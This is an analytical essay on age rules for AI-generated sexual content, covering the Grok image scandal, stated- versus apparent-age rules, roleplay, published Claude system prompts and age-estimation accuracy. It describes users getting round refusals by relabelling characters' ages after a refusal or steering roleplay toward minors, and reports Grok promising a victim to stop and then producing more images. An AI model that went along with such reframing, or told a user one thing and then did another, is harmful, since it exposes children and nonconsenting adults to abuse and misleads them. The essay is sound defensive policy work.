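Salvaggio suggests two ways the sentence could have contributed. By saying that "teenage" and "girl" don't necessarily mean underage, xAI may have led the model to treat its ban on CSAM as irrelevant to requests that used those words. The sentence also put those words next to "underage" in every conversation, which may have made the ideas more prominent. Both explanations are plausible given how language models respond to context, but Salvaggio doesn't test them.

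Several facts suggest that other causes mattered more. Many of the reported requests were for Grok to change what the woman in a photograph was wearing. An instruction about two words has little bearing on such a request, which may contain no word for youth and leave the photograph as the only evidence of age. Most of the victims were adults, and the campaign group estimated that images of children made up less than 1% of the sexualised total. A sentence about minors can't explain why Grok undressed adult women. The sentence was also in place at least two weeks before the surge, so the change in how readily Grok edited other people's photographs fits the timing better than the wording does.

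Nobody outside xAI knows exactly what instructions governed the image tool. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows xAI's published prompts, pointed out in July 2025 that text the company blamed for an earlier scandal had never appeared in them. The published version in December may have been accurate, but that precedent is a reason not to assume so. It is also unclear whether the image tool received the same instructions as the chatbot. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, told PBS that Grok had acknowledged her lack of consent, promised to stop and then produced more. Her account suggests that the chatbot's replies had little effect on what the image tool produced. In the same broadcast, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said she had no visibility into Grok's internal safety systems.

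Staffing may also have mattered. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. A complaint against xAI alleges that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails", and the company is also accused of training its model on CSAM.

A proper test would send the same requests to the same system with and without the sentence and compare how often it complied. xAI could try this, subject to the legal limits on testing. Outsiders can't do it reliably because they don't control the deployed prompt, and because the outputs they would be counting might be illegal to create. Until someone runs such a test, we can say only that the sentence may have contributed to these images. It was a bad rule either way, because a rule that settles every doubt in favour of permission will eventually fail.

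The fix that X announced in January avoids the problem of age. An assistant that won't make intimate images of any real person doesn't have to work out whether the person in a photograph is 17 or 19. It could make an exception for people who consent, but it can rarely verify their consent. The same approach doesn't suit fiction, because invented adults can't give or refuse consent, and a ban on all romantic or sexual fiction would block far more legitimate work.

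### Three candidate rules

A rule for fiction must specify how to determine a character's age. It could use the stated age alone or the apparent age alone. A third option, the either-age rule, prohibits sexual content if either age is under 18. The table shows what each rule does when the two kinds of evidence agree, conflict or are missing.

| Stated age | Apparent age | Stated age decides | Apparent age decides | Either is enough to prohibit |
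|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Adult | Minor | Allow | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Minor | Adult | Prohibit | Allow | Prohibit |
| None | Adult | No answer | Allow | Allow |
| None | Minor | No answer | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Adult | Unclear | Allow | No answer | No answer |
| None | Unclear | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The case for relying on the stated age is that, for an invented character, the writer's statement is the closest thing to a fact about age. The rule is also predictable. A novelist who makes both lovers 25 knows in advance that the assistant will help, and doesn't have to worry that it will judge one of them to be a minor because of their height, shyness or love of cartoons. It also avoids relying on impressions of age, which can be unfair to adults who look young.

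The stated-age rule is weak because the person who wants the content supplies the evidence. A user can easily add an adult age, and the rule would then require the assistant to sexualise a character who is a child in every other respect. Its typical error is therefore a false negative, in which a child is treated as an adult, and this is most likely with the users who have the strongest reason to mislead. Counting only believable stated ages would be sensible, but the assistant can judge whether an age is believable only by comparing it with how old the character seems, so the decision would again depend on apparent age.

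A rule based on apparent age deals directly with false labels. Readers and viewers respond to how a character appears, and a picture can lose its caption the first time someone copies it. The rule also resembles the British test for drawings.

But the apparent-age rule can lead to mistakes in both directions. An assistant following it may refuse a scene about a young-looking woman of 30, or allow one about a 16-year-old whom the writer describes as tall, worldly and mature. The second mistake contradicts the definition of a minor, since a mature 16-year-old is still a minor. This objection has a good answer in prose, because a reasonable reader who learns that a character is 16 will think of the character as 16, however mature they seem, so the stated age is part of the impression. That answer works less well for pictures, where the figure may look adult and the only sign of a younger age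 may be in the request or the source work, which the assistant has seen but a viewer would not.

The either-age rule prohibits sexual content about a childlike character even if the character is labeled an adult, and about a character whose stated age is 16 even if they look mature. It also suits a global service, because some countries' laws give more weight to stated age and others to appearance.

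Like any second check that can block a request, this rule produces more false positives. Once evidence of youth prohibits a scene, no amount of evidence of adulthood can make it acceptable. Applied carelessly, the rule would let a single detail decide the outcome. An assistant might refuse a scene about a married couple in their forties who meet again at a school reunion, because the story mentions a classroom.

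The rule should apply to conclusions about age, not to individual cues. A classroom is one cue, but the story as a whole gives the impression of two middle-aged people. The assistant should refuse the scene if a depicted person has a stated age under 18, or if everything known about that person, taken together, gives the impression of someone under 18. Read this way, the either-age rule is the best of the three. Some false positives will remain, such as a 30-year-old who looks 16 in a drawing, but avoiding them with either of the alternatives would lead to worse errors.

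The rule should also cover photographs of real people. If the assistant learns that the woman in a picture is 16, it should treat her as a minor even if she looks 22 and the user says she is 22. A ban on intimate images of all real people usually applies already, but the rule for minors should still cover her, in case an operator later relaxes the wider ban.

The bottom row of the table is the love scene between two people home from school. Their ages are not stated and their apparent ages are unclear, so none of the three rules can settle the case. Even after choosing the right evidence, whoever writes the rule still has to decide what the assistant should do when that evidence is not enough.

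### The parts of a usable rule

A usable rule has to define who counts as a minor and what it means to sexualise someone. "Under 18 everywhere" is enough to define a minor, and Anthropic's wording is a good model. Without a definition of sexualising, the assistant will either refuse ordinary stories about teenagers falling in love or write suggestive ones because nothing explicit happens.

The rule should cover real and invented people in prose, pictures, audio and roleplay. It should also include OpenAI's point about transformations, because otherwise a user could supply a prohibited scene and ask only for a better version. Content that isn't sexual falls outside the rule, so the assistant needn't work out anyone's age before it helps with a school story or a history essay.

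The order of precedence settles conflicts in the evidence or the instructions. A stated adult age shouldn't override a childlike impression, and advice to assume good intent shouldn't override the ban. Assuming good intent is a reason to decline politely, offer an alternative and avoid accusing anyone, but it isn't evidence of a character's age.

Rules most often leave out what an assistant should do by default when a character's age is unclear. They need to state this default because a model without one will respond inconsistently. For sexual content, the default should be not to proceed on a guess about age. The assistant could instead ask, decline, leave out the sexual content or make the characters clearly adult, and the best option will vary with the kind of request. How much doubt should trigger the default depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

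Exceptions should be narrow and should depend on how the text treats minors. Sexual health education, news reporting, abuse prevention and survivors' accounts all openly involve minors, and an assistant can help with them without sexualising anyone. An exception for "serious literature" would be much harder to apply, since an assistant can't weigh a work's merit as a court would.

Finally, the rule has to state what operators and users can't change. If a developer makes the ban a root rule but lists the method for judging age among the guidelines, which context can override, a user could change what counts as a minor without touching the ban. OpenAI says lower-level content shouldn't influence how the model interprets higher-level rules, and that principle is useful here. Users can still supply facts about their own stories, such as a character's job or the year in which a sequel takes place,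 but they can't decide how much those facts count. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and the passage doesn't list any clauses that must stay fixed. A child-safety rule is clearer if it lists the clauses that no contract can change.

Put together, the parts fit into a paragraph:

> The assistant never sexualises a minor, meaning anyone under 18 in any country. This covers real and fictional people, every medium, and edits to material that a user supplies. A person counts as a minor if their actual or stated age is under 18, or if the work as a whole makes them seem under 18. A claim of adulthood doesn't override that impression. If the age is still unclear, the assistant doesn't produce sexual content about the person. It may discuss sexual health, abuse and prevention factually, and may help survivors with their own accounts,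 without sexual or graphic detail. No operator or user can change this rule or how it judges age.

Under this rule, the assistant doesn't have to refuse the request about two people home from school. The user has left the ages open, so on a service that permits love scenes, the assistant can write about two university students in their twenties who are recognisably adults throughout. This differs from giving a childlike character an adult age, because these characters also come across as adults. If the user replies that the characters are 16, or if earlier chapters have shown them in their fourth year of secondary school, their ages are no longer open and the assistant declines the scene.

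## Applying the rule to stories and roleplay

An assistant applying this rule to a piece of writing has to make several judgements, and their order affects the result. If it looks first for signs of youth, it will find them in a history essay or a story about a family holiday, where nobody's age matters.

### The order of judgement

The assistant should first decide whether the content is sexual or would become sexual if the assistant fulfilled the request. If not, it can help without further checks, as is the case for most fiction. It should consider tone as well as explicit detail, because a writer can try to arouse the reader without describing any sexual act.

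If the content is sexual, the assistant has to work out whom it depicts, because only those people's ages matter. For example, if two teachers in their forties spend most of a chapter among their pupils, the pupils' ages have no bearing on a later scene between the teachers alone. In a roleplay, the people depicted include the character the assistant plays and, when users play themselves, the user. The assistant has to judge each person's age separately, because the presence of one obvious adult doesn't show that anyone else in the scene is an adult.

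Next, the assistant gathers all the evidence about each person's age from the whole conversation and any files the user has shared. It should decide whether the evidence points to an adult only after considering all of it together. If it judged each detail as it came up, it might refuse a scene because of a mention of homework, before reading that the character is a teacher marking it. The assistant can choose a reply once it has a view of everyone's age.

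OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) includes the aim that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revised Model Spec also has a new subsection on context, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. That helps a model understand the user's purpose, but a memory that the user writes crime novels isn't evidence that a character is an adult.

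Worked examples could teach a model where judgement is needed if they covered hard cases. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult situations. That criticism is about the Model Spec in general, but the older example about a plainly underage character has the same weakness.

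### Weighing the cues

Age cues in text fall into a few kinds, and each can mislead.

An explicit age is the clearest evidence. It may be a number, or a birth year that can be compared with the year of the story. Under the either-age rule, the assistant treats a character as a minor if the stated age is below 18, but accepts a stated adult age only if it fits the rest of the story. The rule treats the two differently because someone who wants a sexual scene gains nothing by falsely saying a character is 16, but may gain a great deal by falsely saying a character is 20.

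Life stage covers school, work, marriage, parenthood and anything else people tend to do at a certain age. The age these cues suggest varies by place and period. Some people start university at 17, and a historical novel may include a bride of 15, who is a minor under the rule regardless of the customs of her time.

A character from an existing book, film or game usually has an age in the source work, but the assistant may misremember it, or the source may follow the character from childhood into middle age. Fan fiction often moves characters forward in time, legitimately. The assistant should check whether the story gives the character an adult's life and history or the user has changed only the stated age. If readers know a character only as a child, the name alone will remind them of that child, and a cautious service has good reason to decline sexual content about the character at any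 stated age.

Description includes how a character looks, speaks and behaves, and how other characters treat them. A single trait is weak evidence of youth, since many adults are small or shy, and some live with their parents or need help with daily life. An assistant that treated those traits as proof of youth would in effect exclude such adults from love stories. A portrayal that keeps presenting someone as a child is much stronger evidence, especially if the childlikeness seems to be part of the intended appeal.

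Earlier turns can contain any of these cues. A user may have mentioned a character's school year an hour earlier, or uploaded a first chapter that includes a birthday party.

The assistant has to weigh the cues together because most of them mean little alone. But it shouldn't simply count them, because several cues with the same cause are worth little more than one. For example, a character might study for exams, have a timetable and come home for the holidays. All three details follow from being a student, which fits a 20-year-old as well as a 16-year-old.

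The same reasoning explains why stating an adult age doesn't cancel a childlike portrayal. The number changes nothing else in the story, so the reader still sees a child. By contrast, a career, a past marriage or worries about a mortgage affect how the character thinks and what happens next. An adult age is convincing when the story would need rewriting if the character were a minor.

### Long conversations and roleplay

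An assistant can read all of a single request before answering, but in a long conversation the story is still unfinished and the evidence about a character's age changes with each message. A user might establish the setting in one message, a character's family in another and a romance twenty messages later. Each message may look harmless on its own, even if the romance involves a character who was described earlier as being in secondary school.

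In an instruction about weapons, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) tells Claude to judge "the cumulative output of the conversation rather than each turn in isolation" and adds that past assistance is not authorisation. Assistants should take the same approach to fiction. If an assistant wrote a flirtatious chapter before it noticed a character's age, that chapter was a mistake and doesn't justify writing another. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI likewise counts the model's own previous messages among the lower-level content that shouldn't change how it reads higher-level rules.

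The assistant may also lose evidence. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know this has happened. If the cut removes the only mention of a character's age, the model could answer differently than it would have earlier, even though nobody tried to mislead it. A sensible product would keep a short record of what the story has established about each character's age, and retain it after older text is removed.

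Writers also change their characters as they work. A novelist may decide in chapter six that the heroine works better as a woman of 30 and rewrite the opening to match. The assistant can accept this as ordinary revision because the new version portrays an adult. That reason doesn't apply if only the character's age changes, just as the story becomes sexual.

An age supplied after a refusal is even weaker evidence. The user now knows that an adult age might get the scene written, so honest and dishonest users are likely to say the same thing. When it isn't clear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI's general advice is to assume that earlier context still matters if that is plausible. The assistant should still consider what it already knew when the user gives a new age.

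This can be unfair to honest writers, because the assistant's first refusal may have been a mistake. The assistant can reduce that unfairness by separating new claims about a character's age from evidence already in the story. If the user points out that chapter two describes the character's twentieth year as a doctor, the assistant has misread the story and should correct itself. If the user only says that the character is 25 after all, the story hasn't changed and the assistant should still decline.

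Roleplay is harder to judge because there is no plot or manuscript to consult, and either side can introduce a new fact in one line. The assistant therefore has to reassess a character's age when a scene turns sexual and whenever a new age cue appears. OpenAI prohibits "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" and has seen users try to coax its models into sexual roleplay about minors. If the assistant learns during a sexual scene that a character is a minor, it should step out of the role and stop. It should not make the character older and continue, because the scene would still involve the same person.

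### Choosing a reply

The assistant can continue, write the story without sexual content, ask a question or decline.

The assistant should continue when the evidence points to adults. It should usually also continue when the user has left the ages open and nothing suggests youth, provided that it makes every character recognisably adult. It can mention that it has done so, so that the user can correct it if they had someone else in mind.

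Leaving out the sexual content works when the user mainly wants the story. If someone asks for a chapter about a family reunion that briefly mentions a romance between two of the cousins' friends, whose ages are unclear, the assistant can write the whole reunion. But it must either cut the romance or make it completely nonsexual, as it would for a 15-year-old character, rather than just tone it down.

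The assistant should decline when someone in the scene is a minor, or when the story as a whole portrays them as one. Declining is the least useful reply to an adult with an innocent request, but sometimes the user asked only for sexual content and there is nothing else to write. After declining, the assistant can offer other help. If a character is clearly a minor, the offer should be general, because suggesting another scene with the same characters invites the user to steer it back to sexual content.

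Asking the user for the character's age has advantages. It treats the user as a collaborator. Honest writers often leave out ages because they already know them, and a short answer may save them from a needless refusal. Some will reply that the character is 16, not having realized that this was a problem, and the assistant should then decline.

The main objection to asking about age is that users who have minors in mind can say the characters are adults. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for love scenes between characters of unclear age, and 20 of them have minors in mind. When the assistant asks, five of the 20 give an age under 18. The other 15 say the characters are adults, as do the 980 users who had adults in mind. The assistant declines five requests and proceeds with 995, including the 15 from users who had minors in mind. Questioning all 1,000 users has reduced the share of such requests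 only from 2% to about 1.5%.

Even this calculation probably overstates the value of asking. A fictional character has no hidden real age, so the assistant mostly uses the user's answer to decide what to write next. Portraying the characters as adults is what protects against a false negative, and the assistant could do that without asking. The 15 users who gave a false answer would get a story about adults either way. Some would then try to make the characters seem younger, and the assistant would have to notice that in the later messages.

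Asking about age is more useful when the answer already exists in material the assistant can't see. A novelist who wants the ninth chapter of an unfinished book has settled the characters' ages in the first eight, so the assistant isn't free to choose them. It could ask for an earlier chapter or a description of the characters. Open questions like these provide more evidence than asking whether everyone is over 18, which makes the expected answer obvious.

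When a story already portrays a character as a child, the assistant should decline without asking the character's age. An adult age from the user wouldn't outweigh the portrayal, and asking would suggest that it could.

### Instructions in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see how one company turns a child-safety policy into instructions. Willison points out that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Cowork or Claude Code, its tools for office work and programming. He also compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found that Anthropic had greatly expanded the child-safety section.

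Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contains a long version of these instructions. Claude must never create "romantic or sexual content involving or directed at minors", or content that facilitates grooming. If it notices itself mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate, it should take that as a signal to refuse. After refusing a request for child safety reasons, it must approach every later request in the conversation with extreme caution and refuse any that could facilitate harm to children.

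Anthropic also tells Fable 5.1 to explain a refusal by stating "the principle rather than the detection mechanics", so Claude doesn't reveal which cues mattered, where the limit is or what test it applied. Anthropic's reason is that "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". The instruction applies to Claude's reasoning as well as its reply.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, is among the newest. It keeps the ban, the warning about reframing and the caution after a refusal, but its child-safety section doesn't include the instruction about detection mechanics. Opus 5 is a different model from Fable 5.1, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned the idea. The Opus 5 prompt adds that when minors show an intent to sexualise themselves, Claude must keep refusing to help even if they later make the request sound harmless. Anthropic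 wrote this rule about real young users, but the reasoning also supports being suspicious when a character's age is revised after a refusal.

Neither set of child-safety instructions includes a specific rule for fictional characters of unclear age, and some of the general instructions support different responses. Opus 5 should decline only when helping would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and a request that is merely edgy or uncomfortable doesn't meet that standard. A model could conclude that a love scene with no ages poses no such risk, or that making the characters adults is the kind of reframing it should refuse.

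The second reading goes too far if nothing in the request suggests a minor. Claude would then be filling in an age the user left open, as it might other unspecified details, rather than explaining away evidence. The warning about reframing makes most sense when the request contains signs of youth and Claude is looking for a reason to discount them. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about characters whose age isn't given.

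The ban on "romantic" content is broader than the Usage Policy's ban on sexualising minors. Read literally, it would stop Claude from writing about a first crush in a school story, which is common in books for teenagers. Both prompts also define a minor as anyone under 18, plus anyone older whom their region defines as a minor. That works for a user who lives where the age of majority is 19, but for an 18-year-old character in a novel, it is unclear whether the relevant region is where the story takes place or where the user lives.

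These instructions seem to have an effect. When Anthropic tested Fable 5, it found room for improvement in some areas of child safety, and it reported that updating the Claude website's system prompt largely fixed the problems. Outside developers write their own system prompts, so the model may behave differently in another company's storytelling app unless the developer adds similar instructions.

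### How much to explain

Anthropic has a strong argument for withholding the details of a refusal. If an assistant names the sentence that caused it, someone who wants sexual content about a child could remove that sentence and try again, learning a little more from each reply, while the character remains the same child.

An adult writer has good reasons to want those details. Suppose the assistant misreads a flashback and refuses a love scene between two married archaeologists without saying why. The writer can't correct the mistake and may change the scene at random, which looks like an attempt to get around the rule. Vague limits annoy people even when nobody's age is in question. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on the company's user forum, a user expected ChatGPT to allow erotica for adults. After it ruled out explicit content, the user asks what it counts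 as erotica.

OpenAI says people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. A company can meet that standard by publishing its rule without explaining every decision under it. In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to attribute its behaviour to the system prompt, partly because doing so replaces "Claude's actual reasoning with an appeal to hidden rules". But Fable 5.1's instruction limits how much of that reasoning Claude can give when the subject is child safety.

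Stating the principle gives the writer most of what they need. The assistant can say that it doesn't write sexual content about anyone who may be under 18, and that it isn't assuming the writer meant any harm. The archaeologists' creator then knows that the problem is age and can point to the chapter with their silver wedding. Someone who wanted a scene about a child learns only a rule that the company has already published. The assistant should state the principle every time without listing the cues that made it doubt the character's age, even though some honest writers will never find out which sentence it misread.

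Those writers need another way to object. Anthropic lets Claude tell people who are unhappy with a refusal about the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to the company but doesn't get the scene written. If the company suspends an account, the user loses much more, so a human reviewer should read the whole story and give a fuller explanation than the assistant would.

Extending the instruction to Claude's reasoning is harder to justify. It makes sense where users can read that reasoning, because they would otherwise find the cues there. But developers also read a model's reasoning to find out why it refused, and leaving out the cues makes mistaken refusals harder to diagnose. A company could avoid this problem by letting the model reason freely and hiding the relevant part from users.

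### Six cases

The cases below assume a service that permits love scenes between adults.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear adults:** A user asks for a love scene between two divorced surgeons in their fifties. | Write it | Their ages, careers and past marriages all point to adults. |
| **No age and no sign of youth:** A user asks for a love scene between two strangers stranded by a storm. | Write it, with both characters recognisably adult | The user left the ages open, and nothing suggests a minor. |
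| **A clear minor:** A user asks for a love scene involving a character who is 16. | Decline | A stated age under 18 settles the matter, however mature the character seems. |
| **Conflicting signs:** A user asks for a love scene about a character with a stated age of 22 whom every chapter portrays as a schoolchild. | Decline | The story as a whole portrays a minor, and the number doesn't change that. |
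| **A survivor's account:** A user asks for help writing about abuse they experienced at 13. | Help, without sexual or graphic detail | The account treats the events as abuse and doesn't sexualise the child. |
| **A non-sexual coming-of-age story:** A user asks for a story about a 15-year-old who moves to a new town and makes friends. | Write it | Nothing in the story is sexual, so the character's age is no obstacle. |

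The survivor's account and the coming-of-age story both involve someone who is plainly under 18, and the assistant helps with both. An assistant that reacted to young ages alone would refuse them. A refusal could especially hurt the survivor, because it would treat their own history as forbidden. The assistant can help the survivor order events, find words for what they felt and decide how much to tell. It shouldn't add sexual detail, and it should stop if the writing turns from an account of abuse into something meant to arouse.

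If the user then wants the 15-year-old to fall in love, the rule proposed here still allows the story as long as it doesn't sexualise anyone. The ban on romance in Claude's instructions is easier for a model to follow, but it prevents teenagers and the people who write for them from getting help with love stories, which are common in school libraries.

The answer in the conflicting case would change if the schoolroom chapters were flashbacks and the present-day story followed a 22-year-old with a job and her own flat. The evidence about her age would then be consistent, since a 22-year-old would have been at school when she was younger. The love scene would have to stay in the present, and the assistant would have to refuse any later request to move it into the flashbacks.

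## Judging apparent age in images

A picture may contain no evidence of age beyond a face, a body and some clothes, whereas a story can establish that a character is an adult by giving her a job, a divorce or a son at university. An AI system working with pictures may therefore have to judge how old a person looks. Image products can check for apparent minors when they receive a written request, when a user uploads a photograph for editing, and after they generate a picture but before they show it.

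### What each check can know

A service that screens a written request before generating an image can use the same evidence as it would for a story. It can't tell how old the figure will look, because image generators produce different figures from the same words. A request for a student reading in a café might produce someone who looks 15 on one attempt and 25 on the next. If the user hasn't given an age, the assistant can make an adult result more likely by specifying a mature adult.

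When a user uploads a photograph of a real person, the evidence of age is the picture and whatever the user says about it. Many of the requests in the Grok case were of this kind, with little or no text about age. If an assistant mistakes a child for an adult, it harms a real child, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it tells a real adult that they look like a child.

Only a check on the finished picture examines what a viewer would see. The check must also consider the request, because under the either-age rule a figure who looks 25 still counts as a minor if the user asked for a 16-year-old. If the figure is invented, the system can easily replace a doubtful result with a picture of someone who looks older. It can't do that with an edited photograph, because a new version would still show the same person.

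OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes how a language model reviews the request and a second model, trained to reason about content policy, examines uploads and finished images. OpenAI also analyses uploaded images together with the prompt, because an innocent photograph and a mild instruction can combine into something prohibited.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, measured how much the prompt check and the image check each contribute. In the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and 685 of the images did. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of those, the image check 87.3%, and at least one of the two 96.1%. If the checks had failed independently, about 2.9% of the prohibited images would have passed both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the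 checks missed the same images somewhat more often than chance would predict. The test covered every kind of prohibited image, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for apparent minors.

### How software estimates age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a picture without trying to identify them. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps. Software finds the face, checks that a living person is in front of the camera, passes the image to a model trained on faces of known age, and compares the model's estimate with a cut-off age. Companies mostly use this for selfie checks on users. An image editor would have to skip the check for a living person because it examines a saved photograph.

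The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of age-estimation algorithms. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results on about 11 million photographs from four government collections: Mexican visa applications, arrest photographs, border crossings and portraits taken in immigration offices. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On the immigration office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

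Average error is a poor guide to how often software mistakes a 17-year-old for someone much older. NIST therefore also tests a policy called Challenge 25, which accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and requires further proof from everyone else. When a minor passes, NIST calls the error a "false positive" because the test is designed to identify adults. In a system designed to identify minors, the same error would be a false negative.

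In the August 2025 tables, the best algorithm passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, the median 7.8% and the worst 52%. These are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth, with each group counted equally. Younger teenagers are easier to recognise, and the best algorithm passed only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 28 reduced the lowest rate for 17-year-olds to 0.5%.

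Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and gaps between groups were shrinking among the algorithms in NIST's May 2026 update. The lowest Challenge 25 error rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That figure can't be compared with the 1.9% above unless both tests used the same mix of ages and groups. No single algorithm is best. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the ages tested, the people photographed, the image resolution and the cut-off.

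The accuracy of age-estimation algorithms varies greatly with sex and ethnicity. Most make larger errors with women. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. At a cut-off of 25, an algorithm from Regula, one of the most accurate overall, passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 1.3% of girls born in East Asia and 0.3% of boys born in East Africa. One from Dermalog passed 31% of girls born in Eastern Europe and 13% of those born in East Africa. An algorithm from Neurotechnology had the widest gap for boys, passing 6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. A developer can't correct these errors with a single adjustment for ethnicity, because they differ between algorithms.

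Age-estimation software makes larger errors on poor photographs. The average error of Yoti's most recent algorithm in NIST's tables was 3.3 years for office portraits and 4.3 years for webcam pictures taken at the border. Jumio's rose from 3.4 to 5.6 years. Glasses also changed the estimates. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST has since begun breaking down errors by the number of pixels between the eyes. Users of an image editor upload dim, filtered and cropped pictures, so a developer shouldn't assume that age estimates will be as accurate as they were for office portraits.

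Estimates can also vary when the person hardly changes. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. His estimated age changed by an average of one to three years from one day's photograph to the next, depending on the algorithm, and most of the estimates were too high. Two pictures of the same teenager could therefore fall on opposite sides of an age cut-off. If one photograph raises a doubt about someone's age, a higher estimate from another shouldn't be enough to remove that doubt.

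Age-estimation software is much more accurate for young children, whose faces change quickly. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. It can usually tell a six-year-old from an adult, but its typical error is larger than the difference between 17 and 19.

### How well people judge age

Human reviewers make similar mistakes. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018) found that people tended to overestimate the age of young faces and underestimate the age of old ones. Their guesses also moved towards the age of the face they had just seen. The first bias is dangerous near 18 because it makes teenagers seem older. Because of the second, someone who reviews flagged images all day may underestimate a 20-year-old's age after looking at several children. Shuffling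 the images and showing each one to several reviewers in different orders would reduce this effect.

Practice seems to help people judge age. In *Experts on age estimation*, Vestlund and colleagues (2009) found that staff from Swedish alcohol shops, who check young customers' ages as part of their job, judged the ages of people between 15 and 24 more accurately than a comparison group did. Unlike shop staff, however, a person reviewing an anonymous picture can't ask for an identity card when unsure.

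Medical training doesn't solve the problem either. Doctors describe puberty with the Tanner stages, a five-step scale of physical development named after the British paediatrician James Tanner. Expert witnesses in American criminal cases used the scale to argue that people in photographs were under 18. Tanner and the paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom objected in *Misuse of Tanner puberty stages to estimate chronologic age* (1998) that the stages measure physical maturity and were never designed to estimate age in years. Healthy people reach the same stage at very different ages, and some adults never reach the last one.

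In *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, Cattaneo and colleagues (2009) asked doctors and other observers to judge the ages of women in images. The women were all known to be adults, but the observers mistook many of them for minors. Physical development can distinguish a young child from an adult, but it becomes an unreliable guide to age after puberty.

This criticism applies to claims about a person's actual age and has less force against a rule about apparent age, but it still limits what an image system can infer from a body. A childlike appearance is enough to prohibit sexual content under the either-age rule, but a mature one doesn't prove that someone in a photograph is an adult, because many 16-year-olds have finished puberty.

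### What a safety margin costs

An age check can allow for error by setting its cut-off above the legal age. The gap between the two is called a buffer. Rijo reports that a cut-off of 25 has become standard where the legal age is 18, a buffer of seven years.

The effect of a buffer is easy to calculate for an idealised estimator. Suppose its errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of its estimates will then be within 3 years of the true age. The chance that it passes someone is

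P(pass) = 1 − Φ((cut-off − true age) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a 17-year-old and a cut-off of 18, the estimate has to be too high by at least one year, or a third of a standard deviation. That happens 37% of the time. With a cut-off of 25, it has to be too high by eight years, which happens 0.4% of the time.

| True age | Mistake | Cut-off of 18 | Cut-off of 21 | Cut-off of 25 |
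|---|---|---|---|---|
| **17** | Passed as an adult | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| **21** | Refused | 16% | 50% | 91% |
| **25** | Refused | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| **30** | Refused | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 prevents nearly all mistakes about 17-year-olds, but the system then refuses 91% of 21-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds.

Real estimators do worse than this. NIST's figures for Regula's algorithm imply a root-mean-square error of about 3 years on office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, the same as the idealised estimator. (This measure gives extra weight to large errors, and for an unbiased estimator it equals the standard deviation.) But the algorithm passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, about six times as many as calculated for the idealised estimator. The two figures come from different mixes of people, but the pass rate is also higher partly because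 Regula's algorithm makes more very large errors than a bell curve would predict. Bias can also raise the pass rate. If an estimator judged one group to be two years too old on average, the rate for 17-year-olds in that group would rise from 0.4% to 2.3%, even if nothing else changed.

The effect on adults also depends on what happens after they fail the check. NIST calls this effect "inconvenience" because a customer who looks under 25 can show an identity card and still buy wine. At that cut-off, Regula's algorithm would send about 13% of adults aged 18 to 71 to a second check, if every age were equally common. An image editor often can't offer a second check, because the person in the photograph may be a friend, a stranger or someone who died years ago.

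### Figures who were never born

The calculation above compares estimates with true ages, which generated figures don't have. As with fictional characters in prose, the standard has to come from people's judgements, in this case of how old the figure looks.

*Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors on APPA-REAL database* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 7,591 photographs, each labelled with the person's real age and the average of about 38 guesses at it. With that many guesses, another group of similar raters would probably produce nearly the same average. But the average can still be wrong about the person's real age, and a generated face has no real age to check the average against.

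A competition described by Escalera and colleagues in *ChaLearn Looking at People 2015* included the disagreement between raters in its scoring. If x is the software's estimate, μ is the average human guess and σ is the standard deviation of the guesses, the error score is

ε = 1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

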